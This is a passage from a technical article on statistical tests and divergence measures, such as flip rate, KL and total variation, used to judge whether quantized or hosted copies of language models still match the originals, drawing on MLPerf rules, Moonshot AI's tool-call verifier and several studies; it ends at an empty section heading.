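An *equivalence test* limits changes in both directions. The whole interval, from 1.645 standard errors below the measured loss to 1.645 above it, must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. Few users would object to a more accurate model, but some changes are harmful in either direction. For example, a model that refuses more requests than the original frustrates its users, and one that refuses fewer may answer requests it should have turned down.

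The table applies a margin of 1 percentage point to three of the Llama copies that Kübler and colleagues tested.

| Copy | Loss, points | Standard error | Interval | Significantly worse? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, FP8 weights (dynamic version) | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.23 to 0.33 | No | Yes |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and intermediate values | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.38 to 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
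| 8B, FP8 cache | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Yes | No |

The 70B copy is very probably worse than the original, but very probably by less than 1 point, so it passes even though its loss is statistically significant. Both copies that pass would also pass an equivalence test.

The copy with the FP8 cache doesn't pass because the data can't rule out a true loss above 1 point, even though the measured loss is below that. With the same loss and flip rate, bringing the upper end of the interval down to 1 point would take about 55,000 questions, more than twice as many as the researchers used.

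A small test therefore makes it harder for the replacement to pass. With 500 questions and a flip rate of 9 percent, the standard error is 1.3 points. Even a copy with no measured loss would fail, because the upper bound on its loss would be 2.2 points. A publisher who wants a copy to pass has a reason to use many questions, whereas with a significance test they would have a reason to use few.

For an 80 percent chance of passing, the number of questions required is roughly

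questions = flip rate × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (margin − true loss)²

At a flip rate of 9 percent and a margin of 1 point, a test needs about 5,600 questions to show that a copy with no true loss is within the margin, and about 22,000 if the true loss is half a point. The company with the 0.75-point margin would need at least 9,900 questions, or about 99 million if its errors cost 200 dollars each. No benchmark is that large, so a test of this kind can't show that a replacement is good enough where errors are very expensive. The company would have to keep the original or find another safeguard, such as having people check the answers.

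### MLPerf's 99 percent rule

The best-known margin in use comes from MLPerf Inference, a series of speed contests for AI hardware organized by the industry consortium MLCommons. A hardware company could otherwise win by compressing a model until it ran very fast but often gave wrong answers, so submissions to the main division must keep a set share of the reference model's accuracy.

The 2019 rules required 99 percent for almost every model. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.46 percent, this meant at least 75.70 percent. NVIDIA, which makes most of the hardware in its list of MLPerf results, gives these requirements for language models in version 6.1:

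| Model | Required accuracy | Required output length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% of 81.91% (exact match) | None listed |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% of 83.13% | None listed |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.9% of the reference's ROUGE scores | More than 90% of the reference's |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% or 99.9% of the reference's ROUGE scores | More than 90% of the reference's |

(ROUGE measures how much of a text's wording overlaps with a model answer.)

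Reddi and colleagues give two reasons for the original targets: they reflect input from end users, and 8-bit quantization could reach them "with considerable effort". Elsewhere in the paper, they call a target of about 1 percent "easily achievable" at 8 bits without retraining.

The researchers probably based their margins more on what was feasible than on the consequences of mistakes. They made one exception to the 99 percent rule, requiring only 98 percent for MobileNet, a small image classifier for phones. They did this because 8-bit versions of such models lost too much accuracy, not because mistakes matter less on a phone. They also required 99 percent for both object detection and translation, although their example of cats and pedestrians suggests that different uses need different margins.

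The intended use has affected how MLCommons measures accuracy more than how much accuracy it requires. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons scored summaries by their overlap with reference summaries, but required exact matches for finding facts in long documents, where a nearly correct answer may be useless. It again required 99 percent of the reference score.

A margin given as a share of the score also means different things for different models. If the original model gets 98 percent of its answers right, a replacement that keeps 99 percent of that score can have an error rate of almost 3 percent instead of 2, an increase of about half. If the original gets 40 percent right, the same rule lets the error rate rise by only 0.4 points. The 70B copy in the earlier table kept 98.95 percent of the original's score, so it would narrowly miss a 99 percent requirement, although it passes with a margin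 of 1 point. A user who is harmed by each wrong answer would do better to set the margin in points.

MLPerf's rule also doesn't account for sampling error. A submission passes if its measured score reaches the target, so one whose true accuracy is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the 99 percent target allows a loss of 0.82 points on 4,388 questions. If 9 percent of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the standard error would be 0.45 points, and a non-inferiority test with the same margin would allow a measured loss of only 0.07 points. The MLPerf rule is much easier to apply but protects much less against a false pass.

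Limits can apply to output length as well as accuracy. In version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) required the average length of gpt-oss-120b's output to stay within 10 percent of the reference implementation's. The consortium doesn't explain why it chose 10 percent. The task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B, which wrote 2.2 percent more reasoning than the original, would easily meet that limit.

### Tool calls in Kimi models

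Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. Kimi K2 often works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps and using outside programs. To run a web search, for example, it writes a *tool call*, a short request in a strict format. After users complained about tool calls on other companies' services, Moonshot AI released the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot AI's own service.

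The verifier makes two measurements. One is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service:

precision = calls that both make / calls the host makes

recall = calls that both make / calls the official service makes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other measurement is the share of the host's tool calls that are valid, which means that they follow the required format.

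Moonshot AI accepts an F1 above 73 percent for K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and above 80 percent for an earlier version, K2 0905. It based both thresholds on repeated runs of its own service, which averaged 76 percent for K2 Thinking, with a low of 75.81, and 84 percent for K2 0905, with a low of 82.71. The thresholds therefore come from ordinary variation between runs, and the model's use affects only the choice of what to measure.

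F1 is also less demanding than it seems. The official service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests in the K2 Thinking test. A host that called a tool on every request would have 49 percent precision and 100 percent recall, for an F1 of 66 percent, only 10 points below the official service's agreement with itself.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a separate evaluation tool, also uses 73 percent as a "rough acceptance threshold" and applies it to the half of the test requests that Moonshot AI has published.

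Moonshot AI doesn't set a cut-off for valid calls, although an invalid call has more obvious consequences. The receiving program may reject it, and the agent then has to try again or give up. The table shows some of the results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. The last column, which is not part of the published results, shows the chance that every call in a 20-call task is valid if errors are independent.

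| Host | F1 | Valid calls | Chance of 20 valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniAI | 73% or more | 99.89% | 98% |
| SiliconFlow | 73% or more | 98.96% | 81% |
| Together | 73% or more | 84.63% | 4% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.46% | 49% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.05% | 2% |

An agent would make far fewer invalid calls with NovitaAI, which fails Moonshot AI's cut-off, than with Together, which passes it. A user who wanted 95 percent of 20-call tasks to have no invalid calls would need 99.7 percent of calls to be valid (0.95 to the power of 1/20). Of these five hosts, only InfiniAI meets that requirement. A user whose agent makes one call per task and can retry it could accept a much lower percentage.

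Hosts can improve their results on this measure without changing the model. Moonshot AI recommends *guided encoding*, in which the serving software allows only tokens that fit the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2's tool calls on a popular serving program, describes the official service's record of no invalid calls as "the gold standard".

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader test, which the company released with its K2.6 model. The company chose each of the test's six parts to expose a particular kind of failure. A competition mathematics test, for instance, requires long answers, which can reveal cache errors and quantization damage that short answers hide. Two other parts test image input, and another tests programming. Hosts must first pass every check that their service handles settings such as temperature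 correctly, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores that users reported. For three of the benchmarks, the announcement gives the official service's scores for comparison, but it doesn't state how far below them a host may score.

### Uses that need very different agreement

Some uses need much less than 95 percent agreement, and others need much more. In speculative decoding, the large model checks every token that the small draft model proposes, so a poor draft model slows the system but doesn't make its answers worse.

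Suppose the draft model proposes three tokens at a time, and the large model accepts each with probability a (which depends on the total variation between the two models). If the acceptances are independent, each pass through the large model produces an average of

1 + a + a² + a³ tokens

This comes to 3.4 tokens if a is 0.9 and 2.2 if a is 0.6, compared with 1 token without a draft model. A draft model whose tokens the large model rejects 40 percent of the time can still be worth using if it runs fast enough. MLPerf allows speculative decoding for one of its DeepSeek-R1 tests, with three proposed tokens per step. MLCommons did not change the accuracy requirement for the final answers, and it banned artificial manipulation of the acceptance rate.

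Regression tests are at the other extreme. Developers use them to catch accidental changes by comparing a program's new outputs with stored ones. If the stored answers are 100 tokens long and 99 percent of them must match in full, the models must agree on 99.99 percent of tokens, assuming disagreements are independent. A 95 percent cut-off would allow 500 times as many disagreements. Disagreements tend to cluster, so slightly lower agreement might be enough, but hardly any ordinary quantized copy would come close.

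Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, can learn from a replacement that agrees with the original far less often. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some components of an 18-layer language model with approximations whose parts are easier to interpret. Their largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of a varied set of prompts.

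The replacement model would be useless as a substitute for the original in a product, but the researchers wanted to trace the steps the original takes to reach a particular answer. For each prompt they studied, they added corrections that made the replacement's output identical to the original's. They then checked their explanations by changing the original's internal values and observing the effect. For this purpose, it matters more whether an explanation passes those checks than how often the uncorrected replacement picks the same token as the original.

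### Models with many uses

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no single use. The publisher of a quantized copy doesn't know whether people will use it to write poems or check invoices, and a hosting company may serve customers who do both. Even one customer's use can change over time. With a cut-off on next-token predictions, everyone can at least apply the same threshold.

One reply is to set a separate margin for each important kind of work and require the replacement to meet them all. A replacement whose true loss exceeds even one margin will then pass at most about 5 percent of the time. But good replacements will fail more often. A copy with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten, so each test needs more questions.

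MLCommons has tried a version of use-based margins in its MLPerf benchmark. For gpt-oss-120b in version 6.0, it set separate targets of 82.92 percent for mathematics, 74.95 percent for science and 84.68 percent for programming. NVIDIA's list for version 6.1 has one figure for all three subjects. If that figure is a combined score, a submission could offset a loss in science with a gain in programming.

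Separate tests also take a lot of computation. To check that the model stays accurate at full speed, MLCommons uses only the science questions, because running all three sets would take too much computation. Moonshot AI's six-part test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

Another reply is to apply the strictest margin to everyone, which is simple and makes sense if the extra precision costs little. But a single customer who needs exact outputs would push the margin to zero, and customers who could accept a 1-point loss would have to pay for precision they don't need.

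Publishers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the loss and its confidence interval for each kind of work, so that users can apply their own margins. The loss for the 70B copy in the earlier table has an upper bound of 0.84 points, so a user with a margin of half a point would reject the copy and a user with a margin of 1 point would accept it. This works only for users whose work resembles one of the publisher's tests. A company that answers questions about its own products would still have to write its own test questions, and at a flip rate of 9 percent it would need thousands of them to show that the loss is within a margin of 1 point.

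## Whether the same number means the same thing across models, texts and tools

People who can't run thousands of test questions often rely on a divergence that someone else measured. One publisher might report a KL of 0.03 nats on Wikipedia articles, and another 0.08 on chats and code. Comparing these values with each other, or with a single cut-off, makes sense only if a given KL represents about the same amount of change in both tests.

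Felicio examined this with 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration included several quantization methods, deleting weights or whole layers, compressing the key-value cache and adding random noise. The five text collections were mathematics solutions, answers to MMLU questions, a partly Portuguese mixture of the two, Wikipedia articles, and the models' own continuations of Wikipedia excerpts. For every copy, Felicio used teacher forcing to measure KL, total variation and the token flip rate at the same positions. The copies belong to 54 combinations of reference model and text.

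### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

When quantization slightly shifts a model's scores, the top token changes only if the shift is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling the shift doubles the number of positions where the top token can change.

KL grows faster than that. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, raising one score by 0.1 produces a KL of 0.00125 nats, and raising it by 0.2 produces 0.0050 nats, four times as much. Flips are therefore proportional to the shift and KL to its square, which gives

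flip rate ≈ k · √KL

Within each combination of model and text, the copies followed this rule closely. An exact square root has an exponent of 0.5, and Felicio's average exponents ranged from 0.48 on Wikipedia articles to 0.53 on mathematics solutions. Each of the nine kinds of alteration stayed, on average, within 5.5 percent of the same curve. The rule works up to about 0.25 nats. Above that, flips increase somewhat faster than it predicts, and it fails for 2-bit copies, which change nearly every top token.

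Flips rise roughly with the square root of KL, so an improvement in KL brings a proportionally smaller improvement in flips. Felicio compared ordinary 4-bit copies of three Gemma models with versions that had extra training to tolerate 4-bit storage. The training cut KL to between 29 and 57 percent of the ordinary copies' level, but flips only to between 55 and 77 percent.

### Concentrated and spread-out divergence

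The factor k, which converts the square root of KL into flips, ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations. Much of this variation came from the text. For the nine models that Felicio tested on all four collections of model-written text, changing only the text changed k by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. k was always lowest for mathematics solutions and highest for continuations of Wikipedia excerpts.

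The main reason is that the rule takes the square root of a KL already averaged over all positions. For example, one copy might have a KL of 0.01 nats at each of 100 positions, while another has 1 nat at one position and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.01 nats, so the rule predicts the same flip rate for both. But the second copy can change the top token at only one position, while the first may change it at several.

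Felicio separates the causes by writing k as a product of three ratios:

flip rate / √(mean KL) = (flip rate / mean TV) × (mean TV / mean √KL) × (mean √KL / √(mean KL))

This equation is exact because the extra terms cancel. The third ratio measures how evenly the divergence is spread. It is 1 for the first imaginary copy and 0.1 for the second. In Felicio's data, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.82 and accounted for 70 percent of the variation in k (on a logarithmic scale). The middle ratio hardly varied, from 0.44 to 0.51.

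The table shows typical values for two kinds of text. The products are calculated from the separate medians, so they are approximate.

| Ratio | Mathematics solutions | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate / mean TV | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Mean TV / mean √KL | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Mean √KL / √(mean KL) | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Product (k) | 0.18 | 0.44 |

In a mathematics solution, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In an encyclopedia article, the divergence is spread over the many positions that have several plausible continuations.

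### Why flips are close to total variation

The first ratio is the most useful for reading published numbers. Across all 802 copies, its median was 1.05, and 95 percent of the values were between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.05 therefore means roughly 5 percent of the top tokens have changed, whatever the model or text. The expected acceptance rate has the same advantage, because it is one minus total variation.

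A simple case shows why the ratio is near 1. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position and the gaps between their scores are evenly spread. A shift of size d changes the top token only where the gap is smaller than d and the shift favours the second token. The shift favours the second token half the time, so the total number of flips is proportional to d/2. The same shift also moves about s(1 − s)d of probability at every position, where s is the top token's probability. Summed over all gaps, this also comes to d/2.

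Real texts differ from this case in two ways whose effects largely cancel. Near-ties are more common than wide gaps, which raises the number of flips for a given total variation. But tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation without adding as many flips.

The ratio is not guaranteed to stay near 1. Felicio proved that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the lead, which also sets an upper limit on the flip rate. The copies typically reached only 16 percent of that limit, so a copy with an unusual pattern of errors could have many more flips than would be expected from its total variation.

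### Converting between 95 percent and 0.1 nats

The factors let us compare the two popular cut-offs. The conversions below are calculated from Felicio's results and don't appear in the paper. The square root of 0.1 is 0.316, so a KL of 0.1 nats implies a flip rate between 0.130 × 0.316 = 4 percent and 0.565 × 0.316 = 18 percent. Conversely, a flip rate of 5 percent implies a KL of (0.05 / k)² nats, where k is the factor.

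| Combination | k | Top-1 agreement at 0.1 nats | KL at 95% agreement, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest factor | 0.130 | 96% | 0.15 |
| Typical for mathematics solutions | 0.18 | 94% | 0.08 |
| Typical for Wikipedia articles | 0.44 | 86% | 0.013 |
| Highest factor | 0.565 | 82% | 0.008 |

The KL and 95 percent agreement cut-offs would be equivalent only at a factor of about 0.16. Most combinations have a higher factor, so the agreement cut-off is usually stricter. The two are fairly close on mathematics solutions. On Wikipedia articles, a copy with a KL of 0.05 nats would easily pass the KL cut-off but fail the agreement cut-off, because it would agree with the original only about 90 percent of the time.

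The llama.cpp documentation allows a check on a model outside Felicio's study, Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia articles, its 2-bit copy has a KL of 0.109 nats and 85.6 percent agreement, which matches the prediction from the typical Wikipedia factor. Its 4-bit copy has a KL of 0.0127 nats and 94.7 percent agreement, slightly below the predicted 95.1 percent. The 4-bit copy just misses the 95 percent cut-off, although its KL is only about an eighth of 0.1 nats.

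The same 4-bit format gives Llama 3 8B a KL of 0.031 nats, about two and a half times the other model's, but the factor relating KL to flips is nearly the same for both (0.47 and 0.46). So one conversion from KL to flips works for both models on this text.

### Comparing copies from different reports

Felicio also took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differ by at least 10 percent and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower KL. Such a mismatch would mislead anyone using KL to choose the closer copy.

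| Pairs of copies | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL ranks copies reliably within one report, but when two copies come from different reports, it puts them in the wrong order about one time in ten. The error rate is probably higher for copies close to a cut-off, because many of the pairs compared were easy, with one copy nearly perfect and the other badly damaged.

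Total variation does much better, but published reports rarely include it. Anyone who can run both models on the text of interest can count flips directly, which takes no more work than measuring a divergence.

### Two tests with predictions written in advance

Felicio found most of these patterns by exploring data and adding analyses as new questions came up, and therefore registered predictions for two further tests before collecting the data for them.

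The first used eight of the same models on a new kind of text, solutions to Python programming tasks.

| Prediction | Models for which it held |
|---|---|
| Exponent between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Flip rate / mean TV between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Mean TV / mean √KL between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| k within 15% of the value calculated from the three ratios | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

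The second prediction allowed such a wide range that passing it is weak evidence, but the actual ratios were between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was unusually strict, and only 38 percent of the original combinations would have met it. Still, some alterations on code differed from the shared curve by as much as 43 percent.

Copies with half their weights deleted accounted for much of the problem. Their divergence was spread more evenly over the tokens, so they had more flips than expected from their KL. On code, the same KL for the same model can therefore correspond to different flip rates, depending on the compression method. When Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation instead of KL, which was not part of the registered plan, the typical deviation fell from 7.5 to 2.7 percent.

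The second test used three models from outside the original study and included copies that ran on real quantized software instead of simulations. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 copies that ran on real software. On code, the median ratio was below the registered prediction of at least 0.99 for two of the models, at 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 0.987 for Granite-3.3-8B.

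Felicio also used results from one text to predict flips on another. Total variation gave median errors of 9.5 to 15.6 percent for the three models, compared with 34 to 53 percent for KL. Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10 percent. The test provides no evidence about FP8, because 10 of the 12 FP8 runs produced invalid scores.

### Predicting how many draft tokens a model accepts

Speculative decoding tests these conversions in practice. With greedy decoding, the large model accepts a draft token only if both models rank the same token first, so every flip slows generation.

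Felicio ran two Qwen3 models in vLLM, across 12 pairings of large and draft models, on mathematics and programming prompts. Acceptance rates predicted from total variation were off by 1.1 to 2.4 percent on average, while those predicted from KL were off by 2.5 to 5.1 percent on mathematics and 18 to 22 percent on code. The KL predictions used factors from earlier texts, as a reader of someone else's report would have to.

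Better predictions of acceptance didn't lead to faster systems. Felicio combined each measurement with a simple estimate of running time to pick the draft model that should be fastest. Choices based on total variation reached 85 to 100 percent of the best available speedup, and those based on KL reached 93 to 100 percent. Quantizing a model doesn't speed it up in proportion to how much it shrinks, so even a perfect prediction of acceptance isn't enough to find the fastest draft model.

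### The effect of longer and more varied texts

The llama.cpp documentation warns users not to compare its results directly with those of other projects, because the exact values depend strongly on the details of the program. The choice of text can affect the values even more.

localbench uses texts of up to about 30,000 tokens, all in the format the model receives in ordinary use. It says that most other tests use Wikipedia text in pieces of about 2,048 tokens, and that copies score well there more easily. This is its explanation for why its KL values exceed the 0.01 to 0.03 nats that people often see for a popular 4-bit format.

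localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* shows how much the result can vary for a single 8-bit copy.

| Text | KL, nats | Within 0.1 nats? |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.069 | Yes |
| Tool calls | 0.078 | Yes |
| Non-Latin scripts | 0.222 | No |
| Long documents | 0.466 | No |

Even the lowest of these values is about 50 times the 0.0014 nats that llama.cpp's developers measured for an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia articles. The tests used different models, texts and programs, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap. The model probably matters, since localbench found that Gemma models are sensitive to compression of the key-value cache and Qwen models are not. The long documents differ from the other texts in content as well as length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length.

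Another problem is that text a model writes itself can be repetitive. In an early run, Felicio had chat models continue raw Wikipedia text with greedy decoding, and many began repeating themselves. In nearly all of the Gemma texts, more than half of the four-token sequences were repeats. A model gives the next token in a loop a very high probability, so few tokens flipped, and the conversion factor fell to about a tenth of its usual value. Felicio discarded these texts, but an evaluator who didn't notice the loops would report misleadingly high agreement.

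### Missing tokens and the direction of KL

Many programs save time and storage by comparing only the most likely tokens. The result then depends on what they do with the rest. In the capital of Australia example, the true KL is 0.085 nats. A program that kept only Canberra and Sydney could report three different values:

- 0.154 nats if it ignored Melbourne
- 0.054 nats if it ignored Melbourne and rescaled the other two probabilities to add up to 1
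- 0.085 nats if it kept the remaining probability as a single entry

The first value fails a cut-off of 0.1 nats and the other two pass. Real programs keep more tokens, so their errors are usually much smaller. Felicio kept the 64 most likely tokens and combined the rest into one entry. KL over the whole vocabulary was typically 0.3 percent higher, though for one copy in 20 it was at least 11 percent higher.

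localbench uses every token that is among either model's top 40. If a token is missing from one model's list, the program assigns it a log-probability 2 nats below the lowest on that list. The true value could be higher or much lower. localbench considers the error negligible because the top 40 tokens cover nearly all the probability, which is less certain for text with many plausible continuations.

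Its description also doesn't specify which model's probabilities are the weights in the KL formula. The choice makes little difference for two very similar models but can matter a lot for badly damaged copies. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the copy gives them 0.5 each, KL is 0.64 nats with the original's probabilities as weights and 1.61 nats with the copy's.

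### Errors in the arithmetic

KL is hard to calculate accurately for two models that are almost the same, because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In the door example, the terms are 0.02045 and −0.01956, which sum to 0.00089. An error of 1 percent in either term would change the result by more than 20 percent.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* reports that a PyTorch function returned negative values for the two 8-bit copies whose average KL the library understated, at 30.2 and 12.3 percent of the tokens. Negative KL is mathematically impossible. With a different setting, the same function returned exactly zero for both copies. Another PyTorch function returned infinity at nearly every token because many small probabilities had been rounded to zero. With the default setting, the reported KL for an 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58 percent of the true value,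 depending on how many positions the program processed at once.

Even the corrected function overstated the two averages, by 16.5 and 4.4 percent, because the probabilities it received were already rounded. The researchers got accurate results only when they calculated KL directly from the models' scores. Such rounding errors should matter much less near 0.1 nats, where the terms cancel less completely, but they could determine whether a copy meets a very strict limit.

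llama.cpp has a similar problem on a smaller scale. To save space, it rounds the reference model's scores before storing them. In the tests of Llama 3 8B, this rounding alone produced a KL of 0.00055 nats for the unchanged model, so it could account for about 40 percent of the 8-bit copy's 0.0014 nats. In a later comparison of two 16-bit versions of the model, at least a tenth of the positions had a slightly negative KL.

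The model's arithmetic also adds noise. The PyTorch researchers compared two ways of running the same Qwen model, one that reused stored results for earlier tokens and one that recalculated everything. In bfloat16, the true KL between them was 0.0011 nats, so a cut-off of 0.001 nats would have rejected a model with identical weights.

Top-1 agreement can also be affected by ties, because bfloat16 scores are so coarse that the two highest can be exactly equal. Felicio found such ties at 1.16 percent of positions in a typical combination, and at up to 6.21 percent in some. Even the smallest disturbance can change the top token at these positions, and ties caused most of the changes in the mildest alterations. Felicio avoided ties by recalculating the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic for 42 of the 54 combinations.

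### A scale in bits per byte

Some published KL values can't be compared with a cut-off in nats per token. For example, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte between 50 popular models and their 8-bit copies, and 0.49 for 4-bit copies.

One bit is 0.693 nats, so if a token averages about 4 bytes, which is typical of English, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token. That is about 900 times what llama.cpp's developers measured for their 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, and it would fail every cut-off discussed so far.

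The difference comes mainly from the method of estimation. Kishino and colleagues don't compare next-token distributions. They calculate the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 whole texts, which average 972 bytes, and estimate

KL per text ≈ average of d² / 2

Here d is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a text, after subtracting the average difference over all texts. The researchers then divide by the average text length.

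If a copy's errors vary at random from token to token, many cancel within a text, but errors in the same direction add up before the formula squares them. Suppose a copy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.05 nats in the others. The formula gives 0.00125 nats per token when applied to single tokens. For a whole text of 250 tokens, d is 12.5 and the estimate is 78 nats, or 0.31 nats per token, which is 250 times as much.

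Quantization seems to shift the log-probabilities of whole texts consistently. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization changed them in almost the same pattern for eight Llama 2 models, with an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Their estimates are nearly the same for 8-bit and 4-bit copies, but in the llama.cpp results, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B has 23 times the KL of the 8-bit copy. The scale may be useful for comparing families of models, but a value on it can't be used to tell whether a copy meets a limit of 0.1 nats per token.

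### How precisely a test measures agreement

Even with one model, one text source and one program, the result depends on which tokens the evaluator happens to test. If a is the measured agreement and n the number of tokens, and disagreements are independent, then

standard error = √( a(1 − a) / n )

| Tokens | Standard error at 95% agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.97 points | 93.1% to 96.9% |
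| 65,536 | 0.085 points | 94.8% to 95.2% |

In a 500-token test, a copy whose true rate of agreement with the original is 94 percent would pass a 95 percent cut-off about one time in five. The llama.cpp program uses this formula to report its uncertainty.

Disagreements cluster, however, as Felicio's experiments with draft models confirm. In one experiment, predictions that treated disagreements as independent overestimated the acceptance rate for all 43 pairs of models, by a little over 2 percentage points on average. If disagreements always came in runs of four, a test would contain a quarter as many separate events as it seems to, and the standard error would double, to 1.9 points for 500 tokens and 0.17 points for 65,536.

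Agreement also varies between texts. The distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B that Helcig and colleagues tested agreed with the original at 96.1 to 99.6 percent of positions, depending on the prompt, a range of 3.5 points. If disagreements were independent, the range across 15 prompts of that length would typically be about 2.3 points. This suggests that the true standard error is roughly one and a half times what the formula assuming independence gives. An evaluator can allow for disagreements clustering within texts by treating each text, instead of each token, as one observation.

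A larger sample narrows the interval only for the kind of text it contains. With 65,536 tokens of each kind of text, the 8-bit Gemma copy would almost certainly meet a cut-off of 0.1 nats on science questions and miss it on long documents.

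## Whether a small divergence means task performance is preserved

Nikolić and colleagues used 69 quantized copies of two models to test whether copies with lower KL divergence from the original also perform tasks better, as people who choose between copies by KL usually assume. The assumption held when the comparison included badly damaged copies, but they found no reliable sign of it among copies close to the original.

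### Benchmark scores of 69 quantized copies

Twenty-eight of the copies are versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from five publishers, with 2.17 to 6.14 bits per weight. The other 41 are versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, Mistral AI's programming model, from three publishers, with 1.88 to 9.84 bits.

The researchers tested every copy on programming, instruction following, tool calling, general knowledge and school mathematics, including a version of GSM8K that shows the problems as images. They averaged the results into a composite score, but left MMLU out of Qwen's because even the original model often didn't answer in the required format. They measured KL with llama.cpp on Wikipedia articles split into 512-token chunks.

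The table shows the rank correlation between KL and the composite score. A value of −1 means that a copy with a lower KL always scored higher, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| Copies compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41 copies) |
| Near the original | 0.00 (17 copies, KL up to 0.064 nats) | −0.24 (16 copies, KL up to 0.027 nats) |
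| Further away | −0.80 (11 copies) | −0.94 (25 copies) |

Neither correlation in the middle row is statistically significant. The strong correlation over all copies comes mainly from the damaged ones, which have both a high KL and a low score. Someone choosing a copy would normally have ruled those out already.

The result held for all 14 variants of the measurement that the researchers tried, including median KL, perplexity, top-1 agreement, longer texts, and KL measured only on answers to instructions. Across all copies, every variant correlated strongly with the score, but among copies near the original, no correlation was stronger than 0.25 in either direction. For top-1 agreement, the correlations near the original were −0.04 for Qwen and 0.25 for Devstral, so using an agreement cut-off instead of a KL cut-off wouldn't have made it easier to choose among these copies.

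Measuring KL on the task itself helped only a little. For five of the Qwen copies near the original, the researchers calculated KL separately for each answer to a set of programming problems. Average KL was 8 to 22 percent higher for problems the copy failed than for those it solved.

They also paired a sixth copy with each of these five and looked at the 163 to 190 problems per pair that only one copy had solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem had solved it just 42 to 49 percent of the time. This may only mean that the sixth copy was slightly better at programming. It had the highest KL of the six on Wikipedia articles, so its partner probably had the lower KL on most problems.

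### The number of answer flips and their direction

A copy can move further from the original without scoring lower, because the score depends on the direction of the answer flips as well as their number. Write N for the number of questions, V for the number of flips and f for the share of flips that are improvements. The copy gains fV right answers and loses (1 − f)V, so

change in score = V (2f − 1) / N

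V determines how far the score can move, and f determines which way it moves.

On a 1,000-question test, a copy that changes 40 answers, 12 from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, scores 1.6 percentage points lower than the original. A copy that changes 100 answers, 50 in each direction, keeps the original's score, but its KL divergence from the original would probably be higher than the first copy's.

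Kübler and colleagues tested an FP8 cache and FP8 weights on Llama 3.1 8B. Both changes flipped nearly the same number of answers, but improvements made up 45.6 percent of the flips with the cache and 50.2 percent with the weights, and only the cache lowered the score.

Nikolić and colleagues found that KL is related mainly to V, the number of flips. Among the copies near the original, the correlation between the two was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. KL's correlation with the share of improvements was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, and neither was significant.

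The first relationship is expected because a larger shift in the predictions changes more tokens and therefore more answers. But the KL formula doesn't include the right answer, so KL can be only indirectly related to whether answers get better or worse. Small disturbances mostly change answers that the model was unsure about, and these changes can be improvements or mistakes. Larger disturbances also change answers that the model was confident about, most of which were right, so these changes are much more likely to be mistakes. This probably explains why KL and the share of improvements were strongly negatively correlated across all copies (−0.70 and −0.86).

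Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, also distinguish changes in answers from changes in scores. Their measure, correctness agreement, is the overlap between the questions the original gets right and those the copy gets right, regardless of how many each gets right. They report that behaviour diverges even under moderate quantization, and that accuracy and perplexity do not capture this.

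### Programming and mathematics

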